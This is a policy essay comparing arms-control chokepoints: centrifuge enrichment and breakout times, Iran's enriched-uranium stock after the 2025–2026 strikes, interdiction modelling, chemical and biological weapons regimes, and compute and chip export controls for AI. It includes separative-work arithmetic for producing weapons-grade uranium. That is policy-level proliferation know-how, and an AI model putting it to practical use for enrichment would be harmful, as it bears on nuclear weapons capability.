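The separation factor measures how far a stage changes the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. To get from natural uranium to 90%, that ratio has to rise about 1,250-fold. At 0.4% a stage, the growth takes nearly 1,800 stages even in theory. (A centrifuge plant still has hundreds or thousands of machines, because each stage uses many of them side by side.)

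The difference in power use makes a centrifuge plant much harder to find. It uses 160 watts per square metre, about the same as a typical food services building, so it does not stand out in infrared images. The gas inside most of its pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so little leaks out, and instruments can't detect the traces from more than a few kilometres away. Inspectors can use such traces to confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but not to search a whole country. The centrifuge thus proved wrong the 1946 expectation that enrichment plants would be too big to hide.

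In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, asked whether controls on technology could still keep centrifuges from spreading. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. He told MIT News that his team had studied 21 programmes and spoken to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

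Kemp concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, which summarizes the study, puts the number at 13 of the 20 countries.

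Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's comparison of early enrichment with later centrifuge plants. Early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Oak Ridge, which produced much more, cost about $1.2 billion in 1940s dollars.

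According to Kemp, the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He recommends that governments address the reasons states want the bomb, above all threats to their security and the prestige of having nuclear weapons. He points out that Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built weapons. Most states that could build a bomb have not built one, and he thinks this is largely because they value their economic and political ties with countries that oppose proliferation.

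Supporters of supply controls can reply that even a temporary delay is valuable. Iraq began a secret centrifuge programme in 1987 and made little progress until several German engineers helped. It had only just tested a machine when war interrupted the work in January 1991. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 too, but did not test a complete group of 164 linked machines until April 2006. Libya bought equipment on the black market but had no working plant by the time Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give up the programme, so the delay gave diplomats time to succeed.

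These delays had other causes too. Diplomatic pressure led Iran to suspend enrichment for part of the period, and the Iraqi and Libyan programmes were poorly organised. Kemp concedes that a state must know how to run a research programme, MIT News reports, but he adds that technical barriers can worsen the problems of a badly run one. If a state manages its engineers poorly, an export ban that forces it to make its own parts may delay it by years.

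Kemp's sample can't show how much controls achieve, because it includes only countries that tried to develop centrifuges and omits any that export controls discouraged from trying. Building a centrifuge also doesn't show that a country can run a plant full of them for a year. His evidence is stronger against the belief that controls can stop a determined and competent state. If thirteen or fourteen countries developed centrifuges with modest means, the difficulty of building one no longer supports the premise that few actors can make fissile material.

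Not every new method makes enrichment easier. Acton recounts that USEC, a company the US government created to run the country's enrichment, abandoned an American laser programme in 1999 after spending 27 years and more than $2 billion on it. USEC later rejected the Australian Silex process as too expensive and chose centrifuges. A regulator in the 1970s could easily have worried about lasers and overlooked centrifuges.

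### Converting a permitted plant

A state that already has a lawful plant doesn't need to hide one. It can attempt a breakout, using the declared plant to make weapons-grade uranium as fast as possible. It accepts that inspectors will probably notice, but bets that it can finish before anyone stops it.

A centrifuge plant can switch to producing highly enriched uranium much faster than a diffusion plant could. Each centrifuge holds only a few grams of uranium at any time, and the gas passes through few stages, so the plant settles quickly into a new pattern of operation. An operator can feed low-enriched uranium back into the machines and start producing highly enriched uranium within days.

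A power reactor also needs far more separative work than a bomb, because it uses tonnes of slightly enriched uranium while a bomb needs only kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An enrichment plant just large enough to supply one reactor is therefore far larger than a weapons programme requires. Suppose a large reactor uses 20 tonnes of uranium a year at 4%. Each kilogram takes about 5.3 SWU to enrich, so the plant must provide about 106,000 SWU a year. A significant quantity of uranium at 90% takes about 5,400 SWU starting from natural uranium, so the same plant could make enough for about 20 bombs a year. Starting from a large stock of 4% uranium, it could make enough for about 75.

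Breakout time follows from the same figures:

breakout time = separative work remaining for one significant quantity ÷ annual capacity of the plant

For a plant with 5,000 SWU a year, about a twentieth of what the reactor needs, this gives:

| Starting material | Work remaining | Breakout time | IAEA detection goal for that material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,360 SWU | 13 months | 1 year |
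| 4% | 1,380 SWU | 3.3 months | 1 year |
| 20% | 430 SWU | 1 month | 1 month |
| 60% | 110 SWU | 8 days | 1 month |

These times are rough because they assume that the operator has enough starting material, uses every machine and loses no time on the changeover, and they leave out everything after enrichment. Still, they show that a one-year goal for low-enriched uranium is too slow when a centrifuge plant is nearby. Inspectors visit enrichment plants much more often than that. Before June 2025 they were in Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. But daily visits only give earlier warning, and if breakout takes eight days, other governments have about a week to agree on a response.

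A regime can lengthen breakout time by limiting the size of the enrichment plant, the enrichment level or the stock of enriched uranium. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited all three, capping enrichment at 3.67%, and its negotiators aimed for a breakout time of about a year. An operator could also store enriched uranium away from the plant, in a chemical form that the plant can't enrich. This helps with small plants, but it makes less difference with a plant big enough to fuel a reactor, because a state could use that plant to break out quickly from natural uranium.

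Another approach is to persuade states not to build enrichment plants. Suppliers have offered guaranteed deliveries of reactor fuel, which would usually cost a buyer less than enriching its own. But the saving is too small to determine whether a state builds a plant. Even if domestic enrichment cost three times the market price, it would raise the cost of nuclear electricity by less than 10%, and a government that fears an embargo may gladly pay that. Many states also resent being asked to give up more rights while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Proposals for multinational ownership of plants partly return to the 1946 plan and face the same difficulty, because governments don't want to share control.

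### A stock that already exists

Controls on equipment and plants also can't undo past production. The clearest current example is Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency calculated the rest from the plants' operating records. The stock contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. Iran also had about 8,600 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels, in the gas form that enrichment plants use.

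The United States joined the attacks on 22 June 2025. By the end of that month, the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran for their safety, and in early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on a way to restart inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had returned at least once to all but one of Iran's undamaged facilities. They had not visited the bombed sites, so the agency had to rely on commercial satellite images. These showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but they couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying.

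The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped again. In June 2026, the IAEA reported that it could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It had inspected only the Bushehr power plant since the February attacks. In September, its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to comply (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month.

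Nothing had improved by 13 November 2026, when the IAEA circulated another report. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Under the IAEA's guidelines, inspectors should verify uranium enriched to 60% every month, but by then they had missed about seventeen months. According to The Business Times, Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack.

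This doesn't show that Iran has moved the uranium or is building a bomb. Some of the uranium may lie under rubble. In October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. That is some reassurance about the large plants, but so little separative work remains that Iran wouldn't need a large plant to enrich the uranium to weapons grade. A plant with a capacity of 500 SWU a year could bring one significant quantity to 90% in about twelve weeks.

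The IAEA also can't rule out that such a plant exists. It has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it doesn't know how many machines Iran has. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but the agency had to cancel its first inspection when the attacks began. In June 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's growing concern about the site, which inspectors had still not seen by November.

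The air strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, reducing its ability to make more material. They also ended the inspections that tracked the material it had already made. Before the strikes, the IAEA knew almost to the kilogram how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran had. The strikes may still have delayed an Iranian bomb, but nobody outside Iran can now say by how much.

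A country can reverse a buildup of enriched uranium by diluting the material or sending it abroad, whereas the spread of published model weights can't be reversed. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. To verify a similar deal today, inspectors would first have to find Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and measure it again.

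## How to tell which step a regime should control

Regimes control fissile material partly because it is hard to make and partly because every nuclear weapon needs it. Centrifuges made enrichment far cheaper, but a uranium bomb still needs enriched uranium, so a regime that monitors the material still covers every builder who takes the uranium route. If builders can avoid the hardest step by taking a slightly longer route, controlling that step will only divert them. Controlling a step that all routes share would stop every builder, even if that step is easy.

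### A pathway as a network of tasks

Project planners have a standard way to look for such bridges. They list every task, estimate how long each one takes, and record which tasks have to wait for others. Some tasks run side by side, so the project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path. A delay to any task on this path delays the whole project. Tasks off the path have slack, which is how long they can slip before holding anything up. If a new house needs its kitchen cupboards in June and the joiner can deliver them in April, the order has two months of slack.

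A weapons pathway also contains alternatives. The builder has to finish every task on the chosen route, can ignore the tasks on the other routes, and will normally take whichever route is quickest. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, turned this into a problem for the regulator, which they call the interdictor. The regulator can delay tasks by embargo, sabotage or bombing, but a limited supply of money or diplomatic goodwill restricts how many. It moves first. The builder then sees which tasks it has delayed and makes a new plan, perhaps switching routes or paying to speed some tasks up. In symbols, the regulator wants

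T* = max over X of [ min over P of T(P, X) ]

where X is the set of tasks the regulator delays, P is the builder's plan, and T(P, X) is the length of the critical path under that plan. The builder chooses the plan with the smallest T, and the regulator chooses X to make even that smallest T as large as possible.

Military planners who saw this problem typically assumed that the best targets were the critical tasks with the longest delays. Brown and colleagues give a small counterexample with six tasks. Five of them form the critical path. Each takes four weeks, with a one-week gap before the next, so the project takes 24 weeks, and the regulator can delay any one of them by two weeks. The remaining task takes 12 weeks and runs alongside three of the critical tasks. Those three take 14 weeks including the gaps, so the long task has two weeks of slack. The regulator can delay it by six weeks.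 For a single delay, as long as the builder keeps to the same plan,

time added to the project = delay − slack (or zero, if the slack is larger)

Delaying a critical task adds 2 − 0 = 2 weeks, and delaying the long task adds 6 − 2 = 4 weeks, so the long task is the better target even though it is off the critical path.

One delay can also change the effect of another. Once the regulator has delayed the long task, a two-week delay to one of the three tasks beside it doesn't delay the project further, because those tasks now have slack. The same delay to either of the other two critical tasks still adds two weeks. A weapons project has hundreds of tasks, too many to work through by hand, so Brown and colleagues used optimisation software.

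Alternative routes can reduce the value of a control much further. Suppose one route to a weapon takes 100 weeks and another takes 104. If a regulator adds 30 weeks to the quicker route, the weapon is delayed by only four, because the builder switches to the other route. Adding 10 weeks to a critical task that both routes share delays the weapon by the full 10. However hard the controlled step is, a control on one route can never cause a delay longer than the extra time the next-best route takes. The centrifuge gave an alternative route to states that could not have built a gaseous diffusion plant.

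### A case with three ways to enrich uranium

Brown and colleagues applied the model to an imaginary medium-sized developing country that wants a first small batch of uranium weapons. It has power reactors, a modern chemical industry and its own uranium. It has joined the NPT and runs the weapons project in secret. The project has about 200 tasks with 600 links between them, and the country can enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, gas centrifuges or an aerodynamic method.

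| Case | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| No interference | 260 weeks |
| Two delays, builder doesn't notice | 356 weeks |
| Two delays, builder knows and adapts | 348 weeks |
| Builder buys highly enriched uranium, no interference | 208 weeks |
| Builder buys highly enriched uranium, two delays | 244 weeks |

Knowing about the delays in advance let the builder recover only 8 of the 96 weeks it had lost, even though it could switch technologies and reallocate all its money. If real projects are similar, a regulator loses little by publishing its export lists.

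In a separate set of runs, where the builder had a limited budget, one delay pushed the finish from 260 weeks to 316, and a second added about 34 more. An extra $100 million let the builder recover about 10 weeks.

Every plan the software settled on included "cascade loading", Brown and colleagues' term for filling the linked enrichment machines with uranium. All three technologies include a version of this task, so the builder couldn't avoid it by switching. At full speed, the three technologies ranged in cost from $108 million to $318 million but took nearly the same time, between 192 and 196 weeks, so delaying just one of them would have achieved almost nothing.

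The shared weakness depends partly on Brown and colleagues' assumption that the regulator will have learned which technology the builder chose by the time it has to act. Cascade loading is a separate task in each technology, but the assumption justifies letting the regulator prepare a delay for each while counting the resources for only one. A regulator that had to guess the technology would lose the benefit if it guessed wrong.

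Buying the uranium saved only 52 weeks out of 260, which suggests that having the material is not equivalent to having the bomb. The builder still needed about 140 weeks of other preparation before obtaining the material, which in the original case ran in parallel with enrichment, and about 68 weeks afterward. The IAEA's conversion times are much shorter because they leave out the earlier preparation.

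None of these figures predicts how long a real programme would take. The costs are fictitious, every delay is a fixed number of months that the analyst supplies, and all the delays happen before the project starts. The model also measures time gained, whereas a regime that controls fissile material aims to deny the material altogether. The case does support the general point that controlling a step shared by several routes remains useful when the builder adapts.

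### Whether a regulator can act on the step

The analyst supplies the delays, so the model does not show how a regulator would cause them. Cascade loading happens inside a building whose location the builder is trying to hide. A foreign government has to find the building first, and even then it may have no way to delay the loading except sabotage or an air strike.

Sastry and colleagues compare the inputs to AI by four properties that bear on this problem:

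- **Detectability:** outsiders can notice that someone has the input or is using it on a large scale.
- **Excludability:** whoever holds it can keep others from using it.
- **Quantifiability:** people can measure it, report the amount and check the report.
- **Supply-chain concentration:** a few firms or states dominate its production, and newcomers can't easily join them.

They rate compute, data, algorithms and skilled people as inputs, and the trained model as the output.

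| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the judgement of researchers who favour governing compute, but most of their reasons are easy to check. Two users can't run different jobs on the same processing capacity at once, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people are hard to count usefully because measures such as citation totals vary by field and favour older researchers.

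Few organisations can produce a leading AI model, so supply is concentrated, but trained models are hard to detect and count. A small number of makers therefore doesn't guarantee a small number of holders, and a regulator has to consider makers and holders separately.

Fissile material does well on three of the properties: its owner can lock it up, inspectors can weigh it, and few states produce it. It is only partly detectable, because inspectors can follow declared material closely but may never find a secret centrifuge plant. Compute is also only partly detectable. Sastry and colleagues point out that a satellite image may reveal a data centre but not which models run inside it. To learn that, a regulator needs reports from the owner, which raises privacy questions.

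### Whether inspectors can separate military from civilian use

A step may have all four properties and still be a poor target if millions of lawful users depend on it. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue that nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so the label "dual-use" explains little by itself. They instead use two measures to study how civilian use affects arms control.

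Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how much its military and civilian development overlap, where and how people deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. A civilian drone may look exactly like a military one, for example, while a battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship. A treaty requires closer inspections when military and civilian activity are hard to tell apart.

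Integration, or how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy, determines what else inspectors might learn. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed models may also see trade secrets, or weaknesses in drones that the treaty doesn't cover. Nuclear plants are separate from most other activity, so their inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspections for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no military risk outside the nuclear programme.

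Together the measures give four situations:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) | Agreement is very unlikely (cyber weapons, modern spacecraft) |

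Vaynman and Volpe tested these expectations on 24 military technologies, dividing some by period to give 29 episodes. They judged that 23 of these strongly supported the theory. The histories are more persuasive than this count, because Vaynman and Volpe assigned the scores themselves and in several cases could not separate the effect of technology from other causes, such as a victor imposing limits on a defeated country.

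Changes in technology can make a step easier or harder to control, so a regulator has to reassess from time to time which step to control. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the missiles stood in hardened silos while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Military and civilian spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

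Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the worst position for arms control, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be everywhere. They suggest that states regulate what others do with such technology instead of who has it, though they acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage. But their forecast is about AI as a whole. Their study excludes the means of production and components such as microprocessors, so it doesn't test controls on a single input. A single step can be easier to judge than the whole technology. Nuclear technology scores low on distinguishability, for example, but inspectors can use an instrument to tell reactor fuel from bomb-grade uranium.

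### Chemical weapons: controls graded by civilian use

Chemical weapons have no equivalent of fissile material. Many toxic chemicals could be used as weapons, and industry uses large amounts of some of them and of many of their ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore defines the weapon largely by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner wants it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control, according to *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a leaflet from Malaysia's workplace safety department (DOSH).

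This definition covers new poisons, but inspectors can't see a purpose. The convention therefore adds three lists, or schedules, of chemicals and precursors (the ingredients used to make other chemicals) that states must declare and open to verification. A chemical's place in the schedules depends on its danger weighed against its ordinary uses.

| | Risk to the convention | Chemical's properties | Ordinary use |
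|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | High | "would" enable use as a weapon | Little or none |
| Schedule 2 | Significant | "could" enable it | Not made in large commercial quantities |
| Schedule 3 | Some | "might" enable it | May be made in large commercial quantities |

A chemical's history also counts. According to the *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) from OPCW, the convention's inspection body, the first criterion for Schedule 1 is that someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* explains that Schedule 1 can also include a precursor used in the final stage of making a listed weapon. That criterion covers a builder who stops one stage short and claims to have no weapon. Acts Online's *Guidelines for Schedule 2* and *Guidelines for Schedule 3* reproduce the softer wording about a chemical's properties used for the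 other schedules.

The strictest rules apply where they burden civilians least. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, whereas companies may make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk if they declare their larger plants and accept some inspections. Banning Schedule 3 chemicals might do more against weapons, but it would harm ordinary manufacturers. Vaynman and Volpe report that even the rules states adopted met resistance from companies, which pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets.

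A regime without a single chokepoint must track many items. *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, reports 2,236 scheduled chemicals declared by states between 1997 and the end of 2023. The handbook's 2024 edition also includes 84 chemicals newly added to Schedule 1, so the lists need regular revision. The IAEA, by contrast, can concentrate on a handful of materials.

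### Biological weapons: a stock that regrows

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no system to verify that states comply. Governments spent years negotiating one, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which other states could observe without inspections.

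Vaynman and Volpe attribute the biological weapons treaty's lack of verification to biotechnology that looks the same in peaceful and military use and has spread through the economy since the 1950s. This is probably right, but it doesn't explain why chemical weapons control fared better. They give modern biological and chemical technology the same scores, rating both as having few military uses and many civilian ones that are hard to tell apart from the military ones. Yet they place the two in different categories, and only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

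Reproduction may explain some of the difference. If a state has 100 kg of plutonium and inspectors account for 99% of it, the missing kilogram is well below the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. But inspectors who account for 99% of a stock of living agent have learned very little, because the rest can grow back. No amount is small enough to ignore, so accounting for quantities, the basis of nuclear safeguards, does not work for living agents. Chemicals don't reproduce, and a chemical arsenal takes an amount of material that inspectors can hope to notice.

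DNA synthesis screening is an attempt to create a control point where none exists naturally. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialised companies instead of making it themselves. Before shipping an order, a company that screens compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. The company can then refuse the order, and most researchers hardly notice the check.

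Screening DNA synthesis orders is a weaker control than restricting fissile material because some routes avoid it. Some dangerous organisms exist in nature or in laboratory collections, so a builder may not need synthetic DNA. A voluntary scheme also leaves out any company that declines to join, and benchtop machines reduce the role of companies by letting laboratories make their own DNA. Screening may still be worthwhile, since it burdens lawful users little and closes a route that new technology opened. But a government that relied on it alone would leave the other routes open.

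### A checklist for a candidate step

A regulator can ask the following questions about any step. A step that the builder can easily bypass won't work as the main control, even if the answers to the other questions are good. Other weaknesses are matters of degree, and better instruments or stronger inspection rights can sometimes make up for them.

1. **Routes:** Does every practical route to the weapon pass through the step? If not, how much slower is the best route that avoids it?
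2. **Time:** How much later would the builder finish, after using up any slack and making a new plan?
3. **Detection:** Would outsiders notice someone performing the step, including someone who was trying to hide it?
4. **Denial:** Can someone refuse the builder what the step requires, and will that supplier cooperate?
5. **Counting:** Can inspectors measure the input or product accurately enough to notice a loss that matters?
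6. **Suppliers:** How many can provide it now, and how long would a newcomer take?
7. **Civilian use:** Can inspectors tell military from civilian use without exposing unrelated secrets, and what would lawful users lose?
8. **Repetition:** Does the builder have to return to the step for each new weapon, or is one success enough because the product can reproduce or others can copy it?

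## Whether large-scale pretraining is the hardest step for AI

Whether large-scale pretraining is the hardest step for AI depends on the goal. It might be the hardest step towards building the most capable general model in the world, or towards building a working weapon that uses AI. It might also be the hardest step towards a fixed level of ability, such as that of today's best model, no matter how many years from now someone attempts it. Each of these claims needs a separate answer. For nuclear weapons the answer hardly depends on the goal, since a crude bomb and an advanced one both need fissile material, and a copy of a 1945 bomb needs as much of it now as the original did.

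### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare uranium enrichment with AI training stage by stage. Mining and milling turn uranium ore into yellowcake, a concentrated powder, and enrichment turns that into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Chipmakers turn raw materials into AI chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that is below or above some level of ability. Each process is slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders may be able to monitor it.

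They admit the match is inexact. Uranium goes into a centrifuge and comes out changed, whereas chips stay in the data centre and process data. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. This matters for control because nuclear inspectors account for the material itself, which a state needs for every bomb, while a regulator who counts chips tracks machinery. Nuclear export lists also cover machinery, and centrifuges spread in spite of them.

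Chips also aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't detect them at a port the way they might detect uranium.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI chips now have the strategic importance uranium had in the nuclear era, and they model their "compute security" on controls over fissile material. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories of chips and use features built into the chips to check their location. These controls are meant to keep chips away from terrorist groups and small pariah states. Against a great power, the plan relies on the threat of sabotage. Under this plan, chip controls therefore have an easier task than nuclear safeguards under the NPT, which must also work against industrial states.

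### What the best model costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. Training took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, at roughly $2 per chip-hour. That is equivalent to running 100,000 chips for about 102 days. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's cost estimates, finds that the most expensive training run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023.

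According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. Another five years at that rate would multiply it by about 3,000. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030. Such a run would need tens of millions of H100-class chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which is more than any university or start-up could raise.

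The high cost of pretraining is a barrier only if ingenuity can't make up for a lack of money. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up the difference. It could invent better methods, but experiments need compute too, and the richest companies pay the highest salaries. It could copy other people's methods, as a small academic team did when it came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy as well, and they have moved on by the time a follower has trained its imitation. Finally, it could train on a stronger model's outputs. Ho thinks this reduces the compute needed several-fold and is the most useful of the three.

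Ho concludes, from evidence he calls limited, that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led its index of general ability with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Both companies are among the biggest buyers of compute, so the rankings at least fit Ho's view.

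### Chip supply and export controls

The chip supply chain is the strongest argument for a chokepoint. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes this concentration but argues against building policy on it.

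Belfield goes further and calls the AI supply chain more concentrated than the one for fissile material. He cites 6 to 59 makers for each dual-use nuclear good, but this doesn't quite support his claim because those makers don't produce fissile material. A closer comparison is with the fifteen states that Acton counts as having enrichment or reprocessing plants. By that comparison, chip production is still more concentrated, but by a smaller margin than in a comparison with 59 makers.

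With so few suppliers, a handful of governments can decide who gets the best chips, and any one of them can undo the policy by changing its mind. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China based on a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration added a worldwide system that gave allies easy access, set quotas for most other countries and covered the export of some trained weights. The Trump administration scrapped it that May. In December 2025, it allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, in return for a share of the revenue, as Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie recount in *The LLM Mirage*.

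By late April 2026, the administration had broadly relaxed controls on some advanced chips while putting a 25% tariff on them, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Congress, however, was considering tighter enforcement through a Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised places. Smuggling was reportedly widespread, and Malaysia and Singapore were alleged transit points.

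The controls leak, but Chinese developers still seem to be short of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), combined. Some of that gap must come from the Chinese companies having less money. But Ho says export controls and weak domestic chip production are among the things holding Chinese companies back, and he doubts that the gap in ability will narrow much in the next two or three years. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that it may be widening.

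The controls haven't stopped China from producing strong models. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that complied with US export rules. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculates that o1, the OpenAI model that R1 resembled, took 4 × 10^25. Chatham House cites DeepSeek as evidence that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. In the race for the very best model, the controls seem to add expense and delay, which a rich and patient state can absorb.

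### Where the compute goes

Pretraining could still be a small part of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of the runs that produced released models with each company's total spending on R&D compute. They used an earlier estimate for OpenAI, and documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

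| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A "final run" here includes post-training, so pretraining's share must be even smaller. The percentages measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a guess about its Hailuo video models. Without those models, the figure falls to about 12%.

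A company that wants to lead needs chips for years of experiments as well as for one large training run, so a chip shortage hurts it more than the price of the run suggests. But a regulation that applies only to runs above a certain size would miss most of the spending. A follower that learns from the leaders which experiments worked can skip many of them. If that were common, followers would spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

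The balance within the final training run has shifted from pretraining towards reinforcement learning. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* recounts that OpenAI increased its pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, but OpenAI then quietly retired it. Developers turned to giving existing base models large amounts of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* says that GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times more training compute for each generation. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on one base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone.

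The share of compute that reinforcement learning now takes is much less clear. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on a company blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. The post claims that frontier developers generally have passed the same point, but one coding model is weak evidence for that. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling up reinforcement learning thin.

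Pretraining may also come back. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, thinks this will happen once the easy gains from reasoning run out, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That will give it the chips for larger runs.

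The hard part of building the most capable general model is getting a very large amount of compute and keeping it for years. Pretraining is one of several uses of that compute, and probably not the largest. A regulator who wants to affect competition among frontier developers should track how much compute each developer holds, because the stage that uses most of it can change within a year or two.

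### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

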